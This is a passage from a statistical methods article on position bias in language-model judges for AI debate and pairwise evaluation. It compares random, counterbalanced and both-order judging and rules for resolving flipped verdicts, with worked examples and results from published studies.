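The factor comes from the slope of the logistic curve. If the judge picks the first of two equal answers with probability *p*, a small gain in merit raises an answer's chances in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), in either slot. Without slot bias, *p* is one half and this product is one quarter. Dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by one quarter gives 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals 1 − *D*². A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8 and keeps 36% of the sensitivity it would have without slot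 bias.

The formula implies that, on Zhang and colleagues' summary comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would keep about 99% of its sensitivity, GPT-4o-mini 75% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 4%. Random order would make all three equally fair between the slots.

The loss is smaller when one answer is much stronger. Cai and colleagues give the exact factor by which averaging shrinks the distance between the judge's probability and one half:

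(1 − *D*²)/(1 − *u*²*D*²), where *u* = tanh((*t* + *c*)/2).

In the example with *b* = 3, the factor is 0.19, which multiplied by 12.2 points gives the 2.3 points found above. As the gap in strength grows, *u* approaches 1 or −1 and the factor approaches 1. The judge therefore loses the most sensitivity in close debates, where an experimenter most needs it.

*OSCAR* tests the formula on a dataset of 990 questions, each with responses from two models. It uses 594 questions to estimate each judge's slot bias and the quality of the responding models. It then uses 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity twice, once ignoring the slot and once allowing for the slot bias already measured. Three of the 18 judges are excluded because their estimates were zero and gave no usable ratio. For the remaining 15, the ratio of the two sensitivities followed 1 − *D*² closely, with a correlation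 of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios. For example, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity was 0.36 when the slot was ignored and 0.67 when slot bias was allowed for.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because once the slot bias is fixed, the equations for the two estimates force their ratio close to 1 − *D*² whenever the orders are balanced and the quality gaps are small. The test confirms that real data are close enough to those conditions for the formula to be useful, but not that Llama-4-Scout would have a sensitivity of 0.67 without its slot bias.

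Judging every pair in both orders and averaging did not prevent the loss of sensitivity. On the same dataset, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity after averaging was 54% of the estimate that allowed for the slot, and gemma-3n-E4B's was 71%. The median across the 15 judges was 93%, so most lost little.

Those few can distort a ranking of judges. Among eight judges with previously published sensitivities, those that chose more unevenly between the slots tended to have lower sensitivity, with a rank correlation of −0.98. A judge with low sensitivity might be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, or it might be able to but usually choose by slot. When the researchers accounted for the slot, the set of three judges with the lowest sensitivity changed on three of four datasets.

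Correcting for position can also change which model ranks first. On MT-Bench, 20 judges compared responses from six chatbots. When the ranking ignored the position of each response, claude-v1 came first and GPT-4 second. Correcting for position reversed the two, and the new ranking matched one based on 1,689 human votes. A single swap between adjacent models is modest evidence that the correction improves rankings.

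### Keeping the order in the data

Psychologists face the same problem when they ask people to compare two stimuli. They often pool the answers from both orders and fit a single curve. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that order effects make such pooled data uninterpretable. They analyse the two orders separately and let observers say that they are undecided.

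*OSCAR* likewise keeps the order in the data instead of averaging it away. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a score and treats the log-odds of a win as the difference between two scores. For each comparison, *OSCAR* sets

log-odds of choosing the first slot = γ(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + *b*,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of the models whose responses occupy the two slots, and γ is the judge's sensitivity. The full version adds terms for the length of the responses and for whether one comes from the judge's own model family. Fitting the equation to many comparisons estimates the scores, the sensitivities and the slot biases together.

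Fitting a slot term requires a record of what was in each slot. An experimenter who saves each verdict only as "winner, loser", without the order, can't fit the term afterwards.

With a slot term, the orders don't have to be balanced. In a calculated example, a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a *b* of 1, and the better response comes first in 40% of comparisons. Without a slot term, averaging would lower the estimated sensitivity to about 0.8 even if the orders were balanced, and the imbalance lowers it further to 0.53. Adding a slot term brings the estimate to 1, the correct value.

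For debates, the simplest equivalent gives each question its own term for *t* + *c* and the judge a single term for *b*. Pooling all the questions first is worse, because mixing easy and hard questions flattens the curve much as mixing the two orders does. In this kind of analysis, questions on which the same answer wins every time in both orders contribute nothing to the estimate of *b*. In *OSCAR*'s calibration data, 2,635 of 4,201 groups of swapped comparisons were informative.

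A slot term can't recover information that the verdicts don't contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of its swapped comparisons, and its estimated sensitivity after the correction was zero. The model may have some ability to tell good responses from bad, but its choices hardly ever reveal that ability.

DIAL also fits a separate slot term for each judge and uses a limited number of human comparisons to move the corrected scores closer to human preferences. Cai and colleagues work out when the data are enough to separate slot bias from quality. One pair shown in both orders is enough to estimate a judge's slot bias, and a loop of pairs that each appear in only one order is also enough. Suppose a judge compares P with Q, Q with R, and R with P, and the first-named response is always in the first slot. Adding the three log-odds of choosing the first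 slot cancels the quality differences, since (P − Q) + (Q − R) + (R − P) = 0, and leaves 3*b*, three times the judge's slot bias.

Debates with two answers per question contain no such loops, because nobody debates the answer to one question against the answer to another. To measure *b* without relying on chance to balance difficulty, an experimenter should therefore have at least some questions judged in both orders.

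In tests with five order-sensitive judges, the researchers used the same order for 95% of the comparisons. Pooling the verdicts without regard to order then predicted human preferences much worse, while the versions of DIAL with a slot term remained stable.

Neither method separates *t* from *c*, so the fitted score still includes any content bias that the model has no term for.

### Ranking answers and comparing groups

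The loss of sensitivity matters more for some purposes than others. Li and Ding studied shuffling a set of items, having a model accept or reject each one, and averaging the verdicts. Their judges scored batches of items in one context, not debates, so the order effects came from earlier decisions and from being first in the batch. But the final step, averaging probabilities over random orders, is the same as in debate judging.

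The procedure becomes almost certain to pick the best item as the number of shuffled batches grows, provided two conditions hold. Each of the judge's decisions must be affected by no earlier decision except the one just before it, and the acceptance rates of the two best items must differ by more than a small margin, which shrinks as batches get larger. Averaging reduces the differences between items without reversing their order, much as it does with the two answers in a debate.

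Comparing groups is less reliable. Suppose one group contains two items with log-odds of acceptance of −2 and 1, and another contains two items at −0.5, so both groups average −0.5. The acceptance probabilities are 12% and 73% in the first group, which average 43%, and 38% for both items in the second. The more varied group therefore appears better by 5 points. Order effects change the shape of the curve that converts quality into acceptance rates, and shuffling the items doesn't make that curve linear.

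Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality but very different spreads. A test that should have reported a false difference 5% of the time did so 18.1% of the time with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. More data raised the rate because it reduced the random error but not the distortion. A standard test based on a model of the order effects reported a false difference between 3.8% and 5.5% of the time.

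They then applied both approaches to a real comparison. Two statistical methods had each drawn links between technical terms, and an earlier human evaluation had found one method's links more meaningful. Three models judged the 30 links that only one method had found, in 160 shuffled batches. With plain averaging, GPT-5.4-mini's results agreed with the human evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5's were inconclusive, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's significantly favoured the wrong method. With the fitted model, the GPT and Claude results both agreed with the human evaluation, and Gemini's were inconclusive. Gemini had accepted 86% of the links, so its verdicts contained little information about which method was better.

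Whether the simulated result counts as an error depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. Li and Ding define a group's quality as its average on the log-odds scale. The share of items the judge will accept, or of debates it will decide correctly, is instead an average of probabilities, and plain averaging estimates it without distortion. But it is a mistake to read a difference in those shares as a difference in the quality of the items or the arguments.

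This mistake can occur when comparing debate with other ways of informing a judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judges often had more slot bias in debate than in the other methods they tested. Suppose debate and a rival method gave the judge equally good information, worth a merit of 0.5 for the correct answer, but *b* was 3 in debate and 1 in the rival method. With the order randomized in both, accuracy would be 52.3% for debate and 59.8% for its rival. The 7.5-point gap would matter to an experimenter choosing a system to use with that judge. But it would not measure the quality of the debaters' arguments, because a judge without slot bias would score 62.2% with either method.

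## Is one random order enough, or should every debate be judged twice?

Tossing a coin for the order makes slot bias help correct and wrong answers equally often, but it doesn't make any particular verdict fair. The Rome judge picks Rome 80% of the time when Rome comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Over several hundred debates like this one, with a coin toss for each, accuracy would be close to 60%, the average of the two. But someone who only wants to know which city is further north gets one verdict, with either an 80% or a 40% chance of being right, depending on the toss.

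A single random order per debate gives an unbiased estimate of an average over many questions, and a second verdict only makes that estimate more precise. But a single order leaves the whole slot effect in the result when the verdict is used to decide one debate or reward one debater.

### Deciding or rewarding one debate

Asking the judge again in the same order makes the problem worse. If the Rome judge votes 101 times and the majority decides, Rome wins almost every time when it is first and about 2% of the time when it is second. The extra votes average out the randomness in the judge's sampling, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the order.

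A threshold has a similar effect. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues required six votes out of eight for the solver to win. Under the same rule, Rome's debater would win 80% of the time in the first slot and 5% in the second. If four of the eight votes came from each order, Rome's debater would win 29% of the time regardless of the coin flip, with the same number of judge calls.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends repeating votes to counter random instability and randomizing the order to counter position bias, since neither remedy fixes the other problem. GPT-4o-mini, one of its judges, chose the response in position A 72% of the time.

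Repeated votes in one order can't reveal slot bias, and using both orders can also help detect other influences. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) compared splitting a fixed number of calls between both orders with making them all in one order. With a Gemma judge, splitting the calls detected an effect of prompt wording more often (95.9% against 71.5% at 64 calls). With a Qwen judge, the two methods detected it about equally often.

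In close comparisons, some judges choose almost entirely by slot. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave three models 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same slot in both orders on 58 of the 60 pairs. Randomizing the order for such a judge turns a close decision into a coin toss, and the verdict alone doesn't reveal this.

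The choice is less clear for rewards, because training averages over many debates. If the reward is the judge's probability, a random order gives Rome's debater 0.60 on average, but each reward is off by 0.20. This adds noise to every update without favouring either slot. Whether to remove it depends on how much work a second reading takes compared with training on more debates.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used both orders in training. A small Gemma model wrote eight moral arguments for each prompt and judged every pair of them twice, which took 56 verdicts for the 28 pairs. Prefix caching reduced the computation by storing the work done on the opening part of a prompt so that later calls could reuse it. Swapping the order of a debate changes the transcript from the first speech onwards, so caching would save only the work on the instructions and anything else before the speeches.

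### Three ways to spend the same number of verdicts

Now suppose the experimenter wants the judge's average accuracy and can afford *B* verdicts. Four quantities determine how precise the estimate will be (*E* and *S* had other meanings in the previous section):

- *Q*, the question variance, is how much accuracy varies from question to question after averaging over the two orders.
- *m*, the mean slot effect, is half the average gap between accuracy with the correct answer first and accuracy with it second.
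- *S*, the slot-effect variance, is how much that half-gap varies from question to question.
- *E*, the residual noise, is the variance that remains in a single verdict when the question and the order are both fixed.

Each verdict scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a given question, the judge is right with probability *a* + *h* when the correct answer comes first and *a* − *h* when it comes second, where *a* is the judge's accuracy averaged over the two orders and *h* is the slot effect.

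With random order, the judge decides *B* different questions once each. Differences in *a* contribute *Q* to the variance of a verdict. The coin adds either +*h* or −*h*, which averages zero and has a variance equal to the average of *h*², or *m*² + *S*. The noise contributes *E*. The mean of *B* independent verdicts has one *B*th of the variance of a single verdict, so the variance of the estimate is

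(*Q* + *m*² + *S* + *E*)/*B*.

With counterbalancing, the experimenter picks exactly half of the questions at random and puts the correct answer first in those. The average effect *m* then helps in exactly as many debates as it hurts, and cancels. Only the differences between questions in the size of the slot effect remain, so the variance is

(*Q* + *S* + *E*)/*B*.

Both-order judging covers only *B*/2 questions. Averaging the two verdicts on a question cancels *h* whatever its size and halves the noise, which leaves *Q* + *E*/2 per question. Dividing by *B*/2 gives

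(2*Q* + *E*)/*B*.

The slot effect has disappeared, but *Q* now counts double because there are half as many questions. With the same number of verdicts, judging in both orders therefore beats random order only if *m*² + *S* is greater than *Q*. It beats counterbalancing only if *S* alone is greater than *Q*.

In this example, *Q* = 0.10, *m* = 0.10, *S* = 0.02, *E* = 0.0975 and *B* = 400. These numbers describe a judge who is right 65% of the time overall, 75% when the correct answer comes first and 55% when it comes second. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

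| Design | Questions | Variance × *B* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 400 | 0.2275 | 2.38 points |
| Counterbalancing | 400 | 0.2175 | 2.33 points |
| Both orders | 200 | 0.2975 | 2.73 points |

Even with a 20-point gap between the slots, judging every debate twice gives the least precise estimate for a given number of verdicts. Judging a question again with the sides swapped removes the slot effect, but judging a new question improves the estimate more because questions differ so much in difficulty. Counterbalancing is slightly better than random order and requires no extra verdicts.

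The ranking changes if the judge is so biased that it always picks the first slot. Averaged over the two orders, this judge is exactly 50% accurate on every question, so *Q* is zero and *m*² is 0.25. Random order would give a standard error of 2.5 points, and both other designs would give zero. Both-order judging would then measure the judge's accuracy very precisely, even though its verdicts are worthless.

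The formulas also depend on what the two verdicts share. In a presentation swap, the judge reads the same speeches twice, so chance variation in the speeches counts toward *Q*. In a re-run swap, each verdict is on a new debate, so that variation counts toward *E*. If the speeches accounted for 0.03 of the *Q* above, a re-run would move that 0.03 into *E* and reduce the standard error of judging both orders from 2.73 to 2.59 points, which is still higher than with 400 different questions.

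Experimenters who judge in both orders can also understate their standard error by counting the two verdicts on a question as independent. In the worked example, treating the 400 verdicts as 400 separate questions gives a standard error of about 2.38 points, when the true figure is 2.73. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues avoided this mistake by averaging the two verdicts on each question before calculating their error bars. Usami and colleagues likewise treat the task, not the call, as the unit of sampling.

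### When there are no more questions

The comparison so far assumes the experimenter can always find another question. Often that isn't possible, because each question needs a known answer and a wrong answer that someone can plausibly defend. Suppose only 200 questions exist, the budget is still 400 verdicts, and the aim is to measure accuracy on those 200. Every design now gives each question two verdicts, so *Q* no longer affects the comparison.

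If the experimenter tosses a coin for each verdict, the variance is (*m*² + *S* + *E*)/400 and the standard error is 1.79 points. If the experimenter tosses once per question and has the judge read the debate twice in that order, the standard error rises to 1.98 points, because the second verdict repeats the slot effect of the first. With one verdict in each order, the variance falls to *E*/400 and the standard error is 1.56 points.

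Both-order judging now has the smallest standard error, and it would for any nonzero values of *m* and *S*. Generalizing from the 200 questions to others like them adds *Q*/200 to every variance, so the ranking stays the same, with standard errors of 2.86, 2.99 and 2.73 points.

The judge should usually move on to a new question while any remain. Once it has judged them all, it should judge the same debates again with the order of the two sides swapped.

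### What the second verdict costs

Budgeting by the number of verdicts makes sense when judging is the expensive part, as it is with human judges. With model judges, producing the debate may cost more than judging it. A presentation swap then adds only one more judge call on the same debate, whereas a re-run swap also requires producing a second debate.

Generating a debate can take far more model calls than judging it. In the main experiments of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, two debaters each wrote three speeches. For every speech, the debater model wrote four drafts and then picked the most persuasive. That makes five calls per speech and 30 per debate, while the judge needed only one. Khan and colleagues chose each speech from 16 drafts, and generated three candidates for every draft so that they could discard those of the wrong length. That comes to 288 candidate speeches per debate,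 not counting the calls that rated them.

If every call cost the same, a budget of 12,400 calls at 30 per debate would buy the following, using the same four values as before:

| Design | Calls per question | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 31 | 400 | 2.38 points |
| Counterbalancing | 31 | 400 | 2.33 points |
| Both orders, presentation swap | 32 | 387 | 1.96 points |
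| Both orders, re-run swap | 62 | 200 | 2.73 points |

Judging twice is now the best design if the experimenter reuses the speeches, and the worst if the experimenter generates new ones. Rereading the same speeches reduces the sample by only 13 questions out of 400, removes the slot effect, and halves the judge's noise. The standard error is 1.96 points if all the residual noise comes from the judge. If it all comes from the speeches, a second reading can't reduce it, and the standard error is 2.26 points, which is still lower than with counterbalancing.

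The break-even point also depends on how much of the noise comes from the judge and how much from the speeches. If it comes from the judge, a presentation swap beats counterbalancing once a debate costs about 1.2 times as much to produce as to judge. If it comes from the speeches, that ratio has to reach about nine. A short debate with one draft per speech could fall between these figures, in which case the choice would depend on measurements from a pilot run.

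### What happened when Kenton's team judged both orders

Khan and colleagues recommended judging every debate in both orders. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested that advice on 128 questions from each of their nine sets, and generated a new debate for the reversed order. Mean accuracy did not change significantly, and its variance fell slightly.

Kenton's team also recorded the average position of the answer that each judge chose, counting the first answer as 1 and the second as 2. Their datasets were balanced, so a judge without position bias would average 1.5. Many judges' averages differed from 1.5. Using both orders did not change the average position and only reduced its variance. The team concluded that randomizing the position of the answers is enough.

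The formulas predict the unchanged mean. Random order already gives the right accuracy on average, so a second order can only make the estimate more precise. With the values from the worked example, a second debate on each of 128 questions would lower the standard error from 4.2 to 3.4 points. Holding those extra debates on 128 new questions instead would lower it to 3.0.

Khan's team had more to gain from judging each debate in both orders because, as Kenton's team noted, the single-order runs by Khan's team always put the correct answer first. With that arrangement, the judge in the worked example would score 75% instead of 65%, and adding more questions would not reduce the error. Judging in both orders corrects it, but so does choosing the order for each question by coin toss. The two teams' results are compatible because Khan's team compared both orders with a fixed order, while Kenton's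 team compared them with a random one.

The advice from Kenton's team is narrower than it might seem. Their test measured average accuracy, and a change too small to reach significance could still be real. The test also used models that were already trained, and the team warns that experiments that train debaters may give different results. Most of the team's own experiments ran each question twice, with the answers swapped.

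### Balanced allocation in other kinds of judging

Two experiments from early 2026 directly compared balanced with random allocation. Neither used debates, but both involved the same choice about how to use a fixed number of verdicts.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that grade one text at a time by choosing from a list of scores, each with a description. Some models favoured scores near the top of the list, and others favoured scores near the bottom. Six judges graded each text ten times under each of three schemes. The balanced scheme put every score in every position equally often, the random scheme shuffled the list each time, and the fixed scheme always used the same order. The researchers measured how well the average grades correlated with human ratings on two datasets, so the six judges provided 12 comparisons between any two schemes.

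Balanced and random orders performed about equally well. The difference in correlation ranged from −0.008 to +0.015 and was within the margin of error in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Balanced orders beat the fixed order in 8 of the 12 and never did detectably worse. The gain was largest for strongly biased judges. For GPT-OSS-20B on a set of news summaries, the correlation rose by 0.083, but for the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B it rose by 0.018.

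For the judges that benefited from more orderings, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%.

This supports random order for averages, but not for a single debate read only twice. With ten readings in random order, the chance that all of them use the same order is 1 in 512. With two readings it is 1 in 2, and when that happens the second reading does nothing to offset the slot effect. An experimenter who can run only two readings should therefore use each order once instead of choosing the order at random each time.

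*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with almost the same mathematics. Some model judges are lenient and others strict, and the aim is to recover the whole panel's average score without having every judge score every response. The paper compares three allocations: every judge scores each response, one randomly chosen judge scores each response, or the judges take turns.

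Each order in a debate is like one judge on a panel that scores responses. Judging the debate in both orders is like having every judge score a response, choosing the order at random is like choosing one judge at random, and counterbalancing is like having the judges take turns. The slot effect cancels across the two orders, just as leniency and strictness cancel across the panel.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, at a fixed number of judge calls, taking turns is never worse than using the full panel or a random judge. They also derive when a full panel of *K* judges beats a random judge. The variance between judges has to exceed *K* − 1 times the variance between responses to the same prompt. With two orders, *K* − 1 is 1, and the rule matches the comparison of *m*² with *Q*, except for the term *S* for slot effects that differ between questions, which their model counts as noise.

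In the experiments, five models both answered the prompts and judged the responses, so the full panel would beat a random judge only if the variance between judges was more than four times the variance between responses. On MT-Bench, the ratio was 3.6 for Qwen's responses and 2.1 for Llama's, so a random judge was better for those two. On a set of simulated therapy sessions, the ratio exceeded four for nearly every model, and the full panel did better. Taking turns did at least as well as either method in each case.

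With five judge calls per prompt on MT-Bench, having judges take turns gave 27% to 40% less variance than picking them at random. Counterbalancing reduced variance by only about 4% in the worked example, because *m*² was a small part of the total variance there, whereas the judges on the MT-Bench panel disagreed strongly about how generous to be. If *m* were 0.3 in the example and the total variance were the same, the reduction from counterbalancing would also be about 40%.

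The researchers also counted how often each scheme ranked a different model first from the full panel's choice. At five calls per prompt, this happened in 20% of repetitions when judges took turns, 27% with the full panel, 33% with random judges and 51% with one judge throughout. With 50 calls, the single judge's figure was still about 50%. A fixed order in debate has the same defect, because more questions make the estimate more precise without moving it towards the right value.

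Zhu and colleagues shuffle the prompts before assigning judges in turn, because one judge could otherwise get all the prompts of one kind if the dataset is arranged by theme. Counterbalancing needs the same shuffling, so that presentation order isn't linked to difficulty.

### Judges who remember the debate

A model can judge the debate a second time in a new conversation, but a person who has just decided that Rome is further north can't read the same arguments as if for the first time when the cities are swapped.

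Medical researchers face this problem in crossover trials, in which each patient receives two treatments in turn. Half the patients take them in one order and half in the other, so that a general change over time affects both treatments equally. The first treatment may still affect the patient during the second period, which is called carryover, so researchers usually leave a gap to let it wear off. A gap is less dependable for debates, because a reader may remember the answer for months.

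Suppose many people judge the Rome debate twice, once in each order, and half of them start with the Rome-first order. On the second reading, each person repeats the earlier answer half the time and otherwise judges afresh. People who start with Rome first pick Rome 80% of the time and then 60%. People who start with New York first pick Rome 40% of the time and then 60%. Overall accuracy is still 60%, the correct average, but carryover hides half of the slot bias by shrinking the gap between the orders within each group from 40 points to 20.

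Average accuracy is still correct here only because both groups remember equally well. If people always repeated their answer after starting with Rome first, and never did after starting with New York first, the four figures would be 80%, 80%, 40% and 80%, and accuracy would appear to be 70%. The first readings would still give the correct accuracy for each order, 80% and 40%. An experimenter can collect those readings by giving the two orders to different people and asking each person for one verdict.

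Khan and colleagues were stricter still and never gave a human judge the same question twice, or two questions about the same story, because the first debate might reveal something useful for the second. This left 200 usable questions for the human judges, compared with 691 for the model judges. Each person judged debates on many stories in a random sequence, with the answer order randomized for each transcript. They used a Latin square, a grid in which every condition appears once in each row and column, to decide which questions each person judged under which method.

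In their 2026 experiments with people, Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate. This also rules out carryover between debates, but it requires many more people, and differences between them add noise. Exchanging the speeches within each round turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates.

When people judge several different debates, one debate can still influence how they judge the next. Usami and colleagues faced a similar risk with a sequence of model calls. Their first experiment used a fixed schedule, so drift over time or carryover between calls could have affected the results. When they repeated the experiment, they balanced when each condition appeared and which condition came immediately before it. Experimenters can schedule human judges the same way, provided that each debate a person judges is about something new.

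Exactly balancing the order within one person's batch also has a drawback, because the judge may use the balance to guess later answers. In another part of their experiment, a single adviser argued for either the right or the wrong answer, and Khan's team deliberately did not give each judge equal numbers of the two. A judge who had agreed with the first several advisers could otherwise have expected the rest to be wrong. Similarly, if a judge knows that the correct answer comes first in exactly five of ten debates, and has already chosen the first answer five times, the remaining verdicts are easy to guess. Counterbalancing over the whole experiment, with an unpredictable order for each person, avoids this.

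Each question also has to be judged equally often in both speaking orders. Liu and colleagues used four detective stories, each debated in only one order. If *Q* were 0.10, as in the worked example, the difference in difficulty between two randomly chosen pairs of stories would typically be about 32 points, which is more than the 22-point gap they observed between the orders. More readers would not reduce that difference in difficulty. Debating every story in both orders, and giving the two versions to different readers, would remove story difficulty from the comparison.

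When the judges are human, their verdicts are the main expense. Khan's team paid its judges $35 an hour for more than a thousand hours of judging. Counterbalancing is therefore the natural choice for measuring average accuracy, as long as new questions are available.

To decide a single question, several people can each judge it once, with half of them reading each order. Khan and colleagues had four to eight people judge each question and tried several ways of combining their answers. In debate, weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each person read a newly generated debate, so part of the gain may have come from averaging over better and worse speeches rather than over different judges.

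## What should be done when the two verdicts disagree?

A judge that flips has picked the same slot twice, so every flip looks like slot bias, even one that arose by chance.

Without any slot bias, the Rome judge would pick Rome 62% of the time in either order. It would still give different answers in 47% of pairs of readings because it is unsure. In about half of these chance flips, the judge would pick the first slot both times, and in the rest it would pick the second slot both times. A very uneven split, like the 794 to 1 that Zhang and colleagues found for Claude Haiku 4.5, therefore points to slot bias. An even split doesn't rule it out, because a judge might favour the first slot on some questions and the second on others.

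Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, reduces chance variation but doesn't remove it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical prompts at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares responses to 500 user prompts against a fixed baseline, 4.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped between runs. Among the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%.

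Some published inconsistency rates include both slot bias and chance variation. For example, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models by having them compare pairs of answers in both orders. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, in which one model had written all the answers.

### Subtracting the chance flips

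*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, from October 2026, separates the two with a measure called the excess, which is the share of verdicts that change after a swap minus the share that change when the judge receives the same prompt again. The study tested ordinary language models, which wrote a short explanation and then a verdict, and typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. Each judge read 439 pairs of responses twice in one order and once in the other. The table shows some of the results.

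| Judge | Type | Changed after the swap | Changed on repetition | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1 4B | Typed decision model | 24% | 0% | 24 points |
| Clef | Typed decision model | 14% | 0% | 14 points |
| Perplexity Decider | Typed decision model | 8% | 0% | 8 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 language model | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 language model | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
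| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 language model | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 language model | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| GPT-4o | 2024 language model | 26% | 5% | 21 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 language model | 41% | 4% | 37 points |

The excess was between 8 and 24 points for the eight typed decision models and between 1 and 6 for the five language models from 2026. The researchers counted a bias only if the whole 95% interval lay above 5 points. All eight typed decision models met that standard, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. None of the 2026 language models met it.

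The claim that the 2026 language models hardly change their verdicts after a swap is true only of the excess, meaning the changes beyond those they make when they reread the same prompt. Qwen3.8-27B changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap, about as many as Clef, which Cloudflare built on the same Qwen model. Qwen's excess was smaller because it often changed its verdict when it reread the same prompt, while Clef never did.

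Perplexity Decider had a bias with no overall direction. It changed 8% of its verdicts after the swap and practically none on repetition, so chance can't explain the flips. But the swap moved as many verdicts towards the second slot as away from it, so checking only for an overall lean would have missed the bias.

The excess can understate the effect of a swap, because a chance change sometimes undoes one caused by the swap. The Rome judge, for example, gives different verdicts in the two orders 56% of the time. When the same order is repeated, it changes its verdict 32% of the time with Rome first and 48% with New York first, an average of 40%. The excess is therefore 56 − 40 = 16 points, but the judge's chance of picking Rome differs by 40 points between the orders. If the readings are independent, the excess on a question is always the square of this gap, here 0.40² = 0.16.

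An excess of 4 points could therefore mean that the slot completely decides 4% of the questions, or that every question has a 20-point gap. GPT-6.1 Sol must be close to the first case, because it rarely changes its verdict on repetition. The figures for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 are more compatible with a moderate slot bias across many questions.

### Five ways to combine the verdicts

After a flip, the experimenter still has to record a result. The main options are to average the judge's probabilities, declare a tie, discard the debate, toss a coin or ask again. For the Rome judge, they lead to these outcomes:

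| Rule | Rome wins | New York wins | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities and pick the higher | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Declare a tie, or discard the debate, after a flip | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| Toss a coin after a flip | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Ask once more after a flip, with Rome first | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Ask once more after a flip, in a random order | 66% | 34% | 0% |

Averaging estimates how often the judge would choose each answer if the order were random. For Rome this is 60%, so Rome wins. Averaging requires the judge's probabilities as well as its verdicts. It favours the answer the judge chose more confidently, and it pulls the result towards 50%.

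In the October 2026 study, averaging the two orders removed the slot bias and made the verdicts fairer, but it did little for the typed decision models' accuracy, which changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Only Tev1, the model with the largest excess, had a gain whose 95% interval excluded zero.

Settling disagreements by coin toss favours neither answer. Rome wins the 32% of cases in which both verdicts name it, plus half of the 56% in which they differ, or 60% in total. A single verdict in a random order also gives 60%, and the two methods have the same expected result for any judge. The second verdict adds no accuracy, but it shows which results depended on the coin. An experimenter measuring average accuracy can instead give each answer half a point when the verdicts differ, which has the same expected result without the extra randomness.

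The tie rule estimates how often an answer can win from both slots. An answer wins only if its lead is large enough to overcome the slot bias, so narrow leads become ties. If an answer has to win outright to count, the rule also favours whichever side benefits from a tie. Discarding the debate removes the same cases but also drops them from the total, so it changes the reported accuracy differently.

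Asking the judge again helps estimate its usual verdict, provided the extra readings use both orders equally. A single extra reading favours whichever answer is in the judge's preferred slot. Rome's overall chance of winning is 77% if the extra reading puts Rome first and 54% if it puts New York first.

The number of extra readings worth running depends on why the verdicts disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* randomized the order of each reading and found that a majority vote needed an average of 11 readings to have a 95% chance of matching the judge's verdict from 50 readings. The most variable questions needed 15. But if the judge always picks the answer in the same position, every extra pair of swapped readings adds one vote for each answer and the tie remains, so a different judge is more useful than more calls to the same one. Experimenters can distinguish the two cases by repeating some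 prompts in the same order.

### Why discarding flips raises reported accuracy

Suppose a judge reads ten debates in both orders, with these results:

| Debates | Verdict with the correct answer first | Verdict with the correct answer second | Result after discarding flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right | Five right |
| 6 to 8 | Right | Wrong | Dropped |
| 9 | Wrong | Right | Dropped |
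| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | One wrong |

The judge was right in 14 of its 20 verdicts, or 70%. If the experimenter discards the four flips, the judge is right in five of the remaining six debates, and the reported accuracy rises to 83%. If flips count as ties, accuracy is 50% when a tie scores zero and 70% when it scores half a point.

Discarding raises accuracy because the judge mostly flips on close debates.

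The rule inflates accuracy even when every debate is equally hard. In the additive model, if the two readings are independent, the log-odds that two agreeing verdicts are right rather than wrong are the sum of the log-odds from the two orders:

(*t* + *c* + *b*) + (*t* + *c* − *b*) = 2(*t* + *c*).

The slot bias cancels exactly, but merit and content bias count twice. For the Rome judge, the log-odds sum to 1.0, so when the two verdicts agree, they favor Rome 73% of the time. A single verdict without slot bias would favor Rome only 62% of the time.

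The 73% would stay the same however strong the slot bias was, but a stronger bias would leave fewer debates in which the two verdicts agree. A judge with a *b* of 0.9 gives matching verdicts in 44% of debates like this one, and a judge with a *b* of 3 does so in only 10%. These two judges would look equally good if an experimenter reported only the accuracy on the remaining debates, so the experimenter also has to report the share of debates discarded.

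### When a tie can't be the right answer

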